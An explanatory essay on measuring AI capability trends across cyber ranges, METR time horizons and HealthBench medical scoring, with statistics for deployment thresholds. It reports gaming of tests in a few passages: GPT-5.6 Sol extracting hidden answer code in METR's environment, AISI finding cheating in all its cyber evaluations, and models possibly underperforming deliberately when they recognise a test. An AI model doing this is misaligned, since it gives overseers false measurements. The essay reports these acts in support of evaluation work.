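# Tracking AI capabilities over time in medicine, cybersecurity and other fields, and using the trend to decide on deployment

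## Why AI systems are tested again and again

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as answer a patient's question correctly or break into a computer network, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes it from impact evaluations, which measure a system's effects on the people who use it. When evaluators give the same kinds of task to successive generations of systems, they can see both how skilled the systems are now and how quickly they are improving. The results can help people decide whether a system errs rarely enough for a sensitive use such as medical advice, whether it has become too capable in a dangerous field to release without restrictions, and how soon defenders must prepare for misuse.

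Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge collections of text. They read and write text in small units called tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

### How a result goes out of date

The plainest cause is a new model. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company compared two OpenAI models on the same hacking challenges. Success on the "Easy" challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on the "Hard" ones from 17% to 39%; neither model solved any in the "Elite" class. (The older model did slightly better on Hard than on Easy, so the labels are at best a loose guide to what an AI system finds difficult.)

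Newer AI models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, even as average scores rise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, puts the share at roughly 10 to 30% in *More compute, more capability*, depending on the set of tasks. A clinic that switches to a newer model therefore cannot rely on its old test results, even as a minimum for how well the new model will perform.

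A model can also change while its name stays the same. A developer may give evaluators one checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training, and then a better one weeks later, as the US developer Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. AISI tested the model on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. "The Last Ones" contains a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. The early checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI reported that this checkpoint failed Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network.

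The later checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that "later iterations of the same model can also meaningfully change our estimates". With ten attempts each, a difference of three against six could be luck. The completions of Cooling Tower are harder to dismiss, because even one shows that the model can carry out the attack.

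Test results can change without any change to the model, because they also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best outside scaffolds of late 2024 raised average success on SWE-bench, a public test of repairing faults in real software, by almost 40% over the best model with only a minimal scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less or the test had become too easy.

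The token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task, has a larger effect in some fields. It can be measured by the change in a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability. AISI estimated that one recent model's 80% time horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first because an AI system uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens.

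Large token budgets need not be expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a harder range named Zero Energy, the median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. As token prices fall, more people can afford budgets large enough to reveal the hidden capability.

In medicine, by contrast, a larger token budget made little difference in one test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that a grading program scores against physicians' criteria. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points on average. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a system can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and help little where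 such feedback is weak. The test used only one way of spending the tokens, so other scaffolds could still produce larger gains.

### A floor for medicine, a ceiling for attack skills

A deployment threshold is a level of performance or capability, set in advance, at which a decision about use or release changes. For a medical system, the threshold is the minimum it must meet before anyone relies on it. This minimum usually includes an acceptable error rate, which is the largest share of cases the system may get wrong and still qualify for a given use.

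When a system detects disease, a single error rate is not enough because it combines missed cases with false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. Suppose a system screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it misses 10 of the ill and raises 45 false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on the disease and on what happens next to each group.

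A developer can release a model as it stands if its attack skills are below the threshold. Otherwise, the developer has to restrict access or add safeguards that stop the model from giving harmful help. Both remedies are weak for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run it outside the developer's control. AISI noted that users can remove safeguards from openly released models quickly and cheaply. The developer also cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

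One test can serve both purposes, but overrating a medical system can harm patients, while underrating a model's attack skills can put a dangerous tool on sale. A scoring rule that suits one case can therefore mislead in the other. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per task and counted the best, which raised HealthBench results by about 14 percentage points over the first answer. When they counted only the first or the last answer in runs where the models received no feedback, results fell on most of their tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. Counting the best answer makes sense for attack skills, because an attacker can keep trying and will know when an attempt succeeds, but a patient can't tell which of several answers is best.

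Defenders of computer networks have a third use for the series, which is to estimate how long they have to prepare before a capability becomes widely available. Restricting one model only delays access until other developers catch up. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This suggests that a test of a closed model gives defenders roughly half a year's notice before anyone can run a similar model without restrictions. AISI cautioned that the figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that came with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the notice could be shorter or longer for the most recent advances.

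An attacker may well work alongside the model, so a full warning would also need an estimate of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. AISI did not measure uplift in its tests on Zero Energy.

### Who keeps the records

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 and had covered more than 30 systems by December 2025. It uses computer-marked question sets, cyber ranges, attacks on safeguards by specialists, and trials with volunteers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes testing before and after deployment, with results going to developers for their release decisions and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence.

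In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. This cooperation goes back to 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, keeps the best-known public series of AI capability measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which is based mostly on software tasks. The series has gaps because METR lacks the staff to measure every release. METR also examines some models before release, under tighter conditions. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research.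 METR did not set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

Developers also test their own models and publish the results in documents called system cards. They have the fullest access to a model but also the strongest interest in the outcome, so outside measurements are worth having even when outside testers get only two weeks to make them.

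### What has to stay fixed

Two results form a trend only if the evaluators changed the model and little else. Carro and colleagues say a report should specify the system's name and version, whether it is a base model or an adapted one, the means of access, the settings, the tools and the budget. It should also specify the tasks, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. AISI recounted that the government institutes that ran joint tests of AI agents in 2025 started from the lesson that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

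AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold in its long-running series of cyber tasks, so that a model from 2025 and one from 2026 face the same conditions. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The low cap also flattens the trend, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. With 50 million tokens, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year, which means a shorter doubling time (the time a measured quantity, such as the time horizon, takes to double). McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched token budgets across a wide range, and reporting the whole curve of success against tokens instead of a single score.

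The test tasks also have to change over time. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated its estimates. The estimates changed, mainly because the tasks were different and because repeated runs vary at random. Anyone comparing an old estimate for one model with a new estimate for another would have mistaken part of that change for progress.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

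If a model solves a task fairly, it has shown that it can do it, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators stopped too early or built a poor scaffold. AISI treats a score as a lower bound on capability when success is still rising as the budget runs out. Its trends report gives other reasons why scores may understate capability, including that AISI often lacks the access it would need to train a model further for the task, as a determined attacker might.

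Underestimating a system's capability matters more when the system must stay below a ceiling than when it must reach a floor. A score above the ceiling is conclusive, but a system that scores below it might still have exceeded it in a better-funded attempt. For a medical floor, a cautious underestimate mostly delays deployment.

Cheating is the most awkward exception to this rule. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the test environment, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, and its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators who count such runs as successes may overstate the skill being tested.

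A faulty test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Help Net Security reported that a router configuration error on Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. There were also no human defenders watching. The lower bound therefore applies only to the task as the evaluators built it, not to a defended company or a hospital ward.

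### What saturation does to a series

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. AISI's cyber series reached this point in spring 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under the cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

Tests become less useful even before scores reach 100%, because evaluators need tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves to locate its limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model was clearly better than its predecessors, but nobody could say by how much, or whether progress had really sped up.

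When a test becomes too easy, the usual answer is a harder one, but scores on the two are not comparable, which breaks the series. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* presents METR's time horizon as a way round this, because it puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time they take people. The method works only while somebody keeps adding longer tasks. METR did so again in November 2026, including more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but people have to mark them, and markers disagree. METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty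 and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

AISI built harder cyber ranges. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy range each time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The NCSC renewed its warnings to British organisations because of these results. Success counts on the range showed a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but they could show little further improvement after that.

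A near-perfect score would be welcome on a test that sets the minimum standard for medical use, provided the questions resembled real patients' cases. But 100 questions can hardly distinguish a system that errs once in a hundred cases from one that errs once in a thousand.

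## How often to test, and how many cases a threshold needs

A system that answers 100 questions without a mistake could still have an error rate of about 3%. If its true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. By convention, evaluators rule out any error rate that would make this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So 300 cases without an error support a claim that the error rate is under 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is under 0.1%.

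One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n, so a claim of "under 1%" needs about 475 cases with one error or 630 with two. Evaluators have to fix the number of cases beforehand, because adding cases after an error until the bound falls below 1% gives a poor system extra chances to pass.

Requiring zero errors also rejects good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. A fairer test would allow up to eight errors in 1,500 cases. It would pass this system about two times in three and still keep the chance of passing a system with a 1% error rate below 5%.

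For a system that detects disease, the evidence for sensitivity depends on how many ill people are tested. If the system misses none of 100 ill patients, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3%, so the result supports a sensitivity of at least 97%. Showing at least 99% takes 300 ill patients with none missed. If one person in ten has the disease, evaluators must screen about 3,000 people to find that many. For a disease that affects one in a thousand, they would need to screen about 300,000, unless they deliberately collected cases.

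The arithmetic holds only if the cases are independent and resemble those the system will handle in use. Thirty case histories, each worded ten ways, do not count as 300 independent cases, because a system that gets one wording wrong will probably get the others wrong.

The same calculation limits what failed attempts can show about attack skills. If Claude Mythos Preview had failed all ten of its attempts at one of AISI's cyber ranges, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26% at 95% confidence (using the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few attempts). An attacker who can try fifty times would probably succeed at least once even at a much lower rate.

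### Five versions, five chances to pass wrongly

Suppose five successive versions of a system each fall just short of the standard, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing anyway. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

That figure is close to a worst case because it is calculated as if every version were right at the limit. A version that errs in 2% of cases has only about a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error, and the chance that at least one of five such versions wrongly passes is about 1%. Evaluators can also reduce the risk with fairly little extra testing. To hold the total risk over five versions at 5%, they need to cut the risk for each to about 1%, which takes 460 error-free cases per version instead of 300.

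Reusing the same questions tends to make the versions' results rise and fall together, which lowers the chance of at least one wrong pass among five versions below 23%. But developers can learn, even without meaning to, which changes help on those particular questions, and this raises each version's chance of passing wrongly by an unknown amount. Fresh questions avoid this problem but require clinicians to write and mark a new set each time.

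### How far capability grows between two tests

Even if evaluators test every new version, they still have to decide how long they can wait between tests when a capability is approaching a ceiling. If a capability doubles every d months and tests are t months apart, it can grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) between tests. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the doubling time for hacking tasks was eight months, and in February 2026 that it was 4.7 months. With tests six months apart, those doubling times give growth factors of about 1.7 and 2.4. With yearly tests, the factors are 2.8 and 5.9.

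A developer that wants to act before a capability crosses a threshold needs an alert level below it. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of eight hours. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months and tests are six months apart, it grows about 2.4-fold between tests, so the alert level is eight hours divided by 2.4, or about 3.3 hours. If a model scores above this, its successor could cross the threshold before the next test.

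The alert level must also allow for the time needed to respond. If the developer needs *a* more months to analyse the results and put safeguards in place, the divisor becomes 2^((t + a)/d). In the example, two months of preparation lower the alert level to about 2.5 hours. If the test also understates capability, the developer must divide again by the size of the understatement. AISI's estimate for one model rose sixfold with a larger token budget, and allowing for an error of that size would lower the alert level to about 25 minutes. In this example, the understatement matters more than the interval.

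The margin will be too small if the developer overestimates the doubling time. A developer that assumed a doubling time of eight months would set the alert level at about 4.8 hours. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, a capability just under that level would reach eight hours after three and a half months, well before the next test.

Few outsiders can check whether a developer has done such a calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, criticises one policy in which the developer promises to test more often if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate but does not define the buffer. A usable definition would have to include at least the assumed doubling time, the longest interval between tests and the time needed to respond.

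### When the tests themselves have gaps

The interval arithmetic assumes that each test measures capability correctly or errs by a known factor. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, worked out what happens when tests can miss a capability that a system has. They place every test on a single scale of danger. Each AI system has a true level on this scale, which evaluators cannot see. Tests above that level always fail, so there are no false alarms. Tests below it may succeed or fail. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeded.

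How good the estimate is depends on the detection rate r(u), which describes how densely and how well the tests cover each level u. If the true level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some lower level x is

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

The chance that every test between x and y missed shrinks exponentially with the sum of the detection rate over that interval.

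If the detection rate has the same value k everywhere, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than s is e^(−ks), and the average shortfall settles at 1/k. Doubling the detection rate therefore halves the average shortfall. The shortfall is smaller near the bottom of the scale because an estimate cannot drop below zero, so tracking looks easier at the start than it will be later.

Bova and colleagues then set a danger threshold at level 5 on a scale that ends at 10, and let capability rise by one level per period. They compared a high detection rate with one a quarter as large. They also repeated the comparison with both rates dropping to 0.1 above level 6, which could happen if evaluators lacked the money to build harder tests. Setting the high rate to 2 and the low rate to 0.5 reproduces their results.

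| Detection rate | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay, if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | close to 0 | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 throughout | just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | about 10% | just under 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | about 40% | 1.27 periods |

The 40% follows from the test rates. Between the threshold and the top of the scale, the tests cover one level at a rate of 0.5 and four levels at 0.1, which adds up to 0.9, and e^(−0.9) is 0.41. The average delay can be misleading. With the lower rate, it falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27 when the harder tests disappear, even though the testing has got worse. This happens because the average covers only the crossings that somebody notices, and most of those that would have been noticed late are now never noticed.

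When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above the level where testing drops off, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80%, even for evaluators with excellent tests at lower levels. A gap in the middle of the scale causes a similar problem. If no tests cover the range that contains the threshold, evaluators can't detect the crossing until capability has passed the top of that range. Until then, the estimate stays where the lower tests end, and progress appears to have stopped.

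Concentrating on hard tests can delay detection. In a variant with thin testing below level 6 and dense testing above it, evaluators noticed the crossing about one period later than with even coverage. Until then, they badly underestimated the danger and would have had little sign that the threshold was near. Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting a fixed budget between tests close to the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers.

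The same equation describes the effect of gaps in time between tests. Bova and colleagues assume that old test results remain valid, so when a new system appears, only the tests between the old level and the new one add information. If evaluators examine few systems, each step covers more of the scale, and they learn less about how danger rises with general capability. In a simulation of commercial pressure, spending on new tests began high and then collapsed. The estimate at first grew more accurate because the early money had paid for tests of the next few levels, so an observer would have had good reason to trust the tests until shortly before they failed. They failed just past the threshold, where the systems exceeded the levels the tests covered and the estimate's error became large.

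Hard tests also take time to make. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles in five months, so a range that is just hard enough when design starts will be too easy when it is ready.

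The delays in the table are not forecasts for real evaluations. Nobody has estimated r(u) for an actual set of tests, and when Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research (another organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour), they concluded that they could not yet translate the results into detection rates. They also concede that real tests produce false positives. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. Despite these objections, I think most readers would grant the more modest claim that coverage just above a threshold determines how soon anyone learns of a crossing.

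### Jumps, and skills that no test covers

A doubling time describes smooth growth, but some changes between models have not looked smooth. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of its earlier trends, and could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. A margin based on a doubling time would not have prepared a defender for the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

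Part of such a jump may come from scoring only finished attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and each step succeeds independently. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 97% per step it completes 38%, and at 99% it completes 72%. Real steps are not independent, and models can go back and retry, but the example shows how steady improvement on individual steps can produce a large jump in completed attacks. Evaluators who also record how far each attempt got can see some of this coming, although defenders care about whether the attack is completed.

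AISI is careful about how far its trend reaches. In a passage that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes, it wrote that the evidence does not reveal how the rate of progress will evolve or when AI will reach specific capability thresholds. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, ask for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends, and they warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. (Theirs is a policy review for the research organisation RAND, drafted largely by language models under human direction, and it offers no new measurements of its own.)

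*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues against waiting to retest until a model seems to have leapt ahead, because by the time a developer notices a jump, it may already be larger than the planned safeguards can handle. Testing at fixed intervals doesn't depend on anyone noticing a jump, but a new model can appear the week after a scheduled test. Testing at fixed intervals and also before each release covers both cases, though it requires more tests.

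Testing more often doesn't help detect a skill that the tests leave out. In the equation, the detection rate for that skill is zero, however many cases the evaluators add. The single scale of danger obscures this problem, because real danger may come from a combination of skills that evaluators test one at a time. Bova and colleagues also point out that a model might deliberately do badly when it recognises a test, which would lower the detection rate for the systems that matter most. The 3/n rule has the same limitation in medicine, where three thousand error-free answers to written case histories don't show whether a system asks a patient the right follow-up question.

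### Academic studies of older models

Testing can also fall behind because evaluators examine models that others have already overtaken. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often this happens in academic research. They found 112,303 papers on language models, dated from January 2022 to April 2026, in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

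Gringras and Salahshoor compared the most capable model tested in each paper with the most capable one available to the public at the time. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. For the 12,668 papers they could place on the index, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about 4 points a year.

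Over roughly the same period, the best models gained about 12.5 points a year, so the median gap equals about ten months of their progress. Some of that gap comes from the choice of model rather than delay, because researchers often test a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is already on sale.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Most papers do not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication for those. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. The only estimate here that does not depend on an assumed date comes from the 746 papers that gave one and whose model had a score. Their median gap was 3.52 points, or a little over three months of frontier progress. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, and medical papers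 state the date far more often than coding papers do, so the lower figure may not hold for the rest.

Publication delays don't easily explain why some papers tested such old models. In 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, though most of these papers named only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5. When they instead chose the likely version by date, the overall median fell only to 9.01 points. Their search also missed perhaps 40% of the relevant papers, but a sample of the missed papers tested models no closer to the frontier.

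Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any experiments, and a general index can misjudge a model's skill in one field, so the audit does not show that any particular finding would change with a newer model. They criticize how the papers report their results. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. A hospital that reads "AI fails at this diagnosis" needs to know which model failed, with what settings and when. Of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether the mode was on. Only 18.4% of all the papers with readable full text gave the date of the test.

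## Repeated question sets in medicine, biology and chemistry

The first medical tests of language models used questions in the style of doctors' licensing exams, and models eventually matched or beat physicians on them, according to Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025). OpenAI then built HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because it judged that many existing tests lacked realistic cases, rigorous checks against doctors' opinions or room for the best models to improve, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

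### How a reply becomes a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which list what a good reply should or should not contain. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 criteria in total, or nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the reply follows instructions.

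GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, grades each reply against its rubric. Each criterion has a point value, which is negative for things a reply should avoid. *TheraAgent* (2026), a paper on a treatment-planning system, explains that the score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations.

Suppose a man writes that his chest hurts. The rubric gives ten points for telling him to seek emergency care, five for asking how long the pain has lasted and five for explaining the reasons in plain words. It deducts eight points for suggesting a drug dose without asking what he already takes. A reply that tells him to seek emergency care and explains why, but also suggests a dose without asking, earns 7 out of 20 points, or 35%. A reply that asks how long the pain has lasted and explains its reasons plainly, but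 never mentions emergency care, scores higher, with 10 points, or 50%, even though that omission could be fatal.

OpenAI checked the grading by comparing GPT-4.1's judgments with those of doctors, and found that they matched about as often as doctors' judgments matched each other. This is reassuring about the marking, which is mostly checking whether a reply contains items on a list. It doesn't show that the list has the right items, or that the points reflect how much harm an omission would do.

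OpenAI's scores for several of its models rose quickly. The "Hard" column below covers a subset of especially difficult conversations, and the "Consensus" column uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 10.8% | 82.6% |
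| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% | 90.0% |

The best score in this series rose by almost 28 points in the eleven months between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. The two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are open-weight. OpenAI found that the larger one scored only about two points below o3, so four months after o3's release, a hospital could run a model that scored nearly as well on its own computers.

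The comparison with doctors changed over a similar period. Doctors could improve the replies of models from September 2024 by editing them, but doctors who wrote replies without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors without any help. The format may explain part of the doctors' low score, since few doctors routinely write long replies that cover every point on a list.

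### HealthBench Professional and the penalty for long answers

In April 2026 OpenAI released a second test, HealthBench Professional, with 525 conversations about clinicians' work in consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

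Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 47.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and xAI's Grok 4.20 36.1. Choosing conversations that models find difficult tends to lower the models' scores more than the physicians', so the selection probably does not explain why three of the four models scored higher. A correct reply loses points for whatever it leaves out, so a score of 43.7 does not mean that physicians were wrong more than half the time.

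GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot that can search medical literature. The 11-point difference from the plain model came from the scaffold (the software around the model), or from how well the scaffold suited the test. A hospital that tests the plain model may learn little about the product its doctors will use.

Long replies tend to score better on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional because they have more chances to satisfy a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a correction for this. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of wordiness and estimated how much extra length raised the score. It leaves the score of a 2,000-character reply unchanged and subtracts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, or 2.99 on HealthBench, for each additional 500 characters. Shorter replies gain points at the same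 rate. GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 2,775 characters on HealthBench Professional, so the correction lowered its score by 775/500 × 1.47, or about 2.3 points, from 40.7 to 38.4.

The correction matters for the trend because successive models write answers of different lengths. OpenAI recalculated the scores of four "Instant" models, the fast versions that do little reasoning before answering.

| Model | HealthBench, before correction | HealthBench, corrected | HealthBench Professional, corrected |
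|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 50.8 | 49.6 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 51.5 | 50.6 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 47.9 | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 51.4 | 38.4 |

GPT-5.2 Instant had the highest HealthBench score before the length correction, and GPT-5.5 Instant has the highest after it. OpenAI highlights a gain of 5.5 points on HealthBench Professional over GPT-5.3 Instant. Most of that gain reverses an earlier decline, since GPT-5.5 Instant is only 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.1 Instant, released about six months before it. The larger GPT-5.5 model also improved only slightly on HealthBench, as the blogger thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5*. These figures cannot extend the earlier series that ended with o3, because OpenAI has since changed the scoring software and added the length correction.

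The newest large models score much higher. Vellum, a software company, summarised the launch results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and gives length-corrected HealthBench Professional scores of 63.4 for Astra and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 56.6. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, a web page that tracks the test, has the same figure for Sol and treats the length-corrected score as the one to compare across models.

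Assuming scores on single conversations have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 100, the difference between two models over 525 conversations has a margin of error of about 3.6 points at 95% confidence. Astra's lead of 2.5 points over Fable 5 might therefore be luck, but its lead of almost 20 points over the physicians is too large to be luck. Evaluators can narrow the margin by comparing the models conversation by conversation.

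### OpenAI's figures on errors

A model loses points on a rubric for omissions and poor explanations as well as false statements, so its score is not an error rate. OpenAI has published separate figures on errors, though it built the tests, trained the models and reported the results itself.

*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a 71% fall over two months in the share of replies to real health questions that automated monitors flagged for at least one possible factual error. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI did not publish the error rate. A fall from 10% to 2.9% and a fall from 1% to 0.29% are both reductions of 71%, and a hospital would need the actual rate to judge whether the system meets its standard. The monitors may also miss errors or flag correct statements, and a reply with a wrong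 date counts the same as one with a wrong drug dose.

OpenAI also tests its models on prompts chosen because they are likely to produce false statements, including a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checks the replies for errors. This gives two rates, the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one wrong claim. The second can be much higher than the first. If a reply makes 20 independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of replies will contain an error. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made significantly fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant, especially on the high-stakes set. It warned that these rates do not describe ordinary use, because the prompts were deliberately hard.

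For a third comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to reply to representative health conversations, with internet access but without AI. Other physicians compared these replies with those of successive models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than both the physicians and the older models. It also missed fewer warning signs and asked more often for information it needed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher than GPT-4o and the physicians in all five categories, with a score of 89.9% for following instructions.

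OpenAI's models can be expected to do well here even if the reviewers were fair, because OpenAI uses its network of physicians both to shape how ChatGPT responds and to write the criteria for its tests. A model that has learned what these doctors like will score well when they, or colleagues with similar views, write the criteria. Other companies' models have not had the same training, which may partly explain their lower scores on HealthBench.

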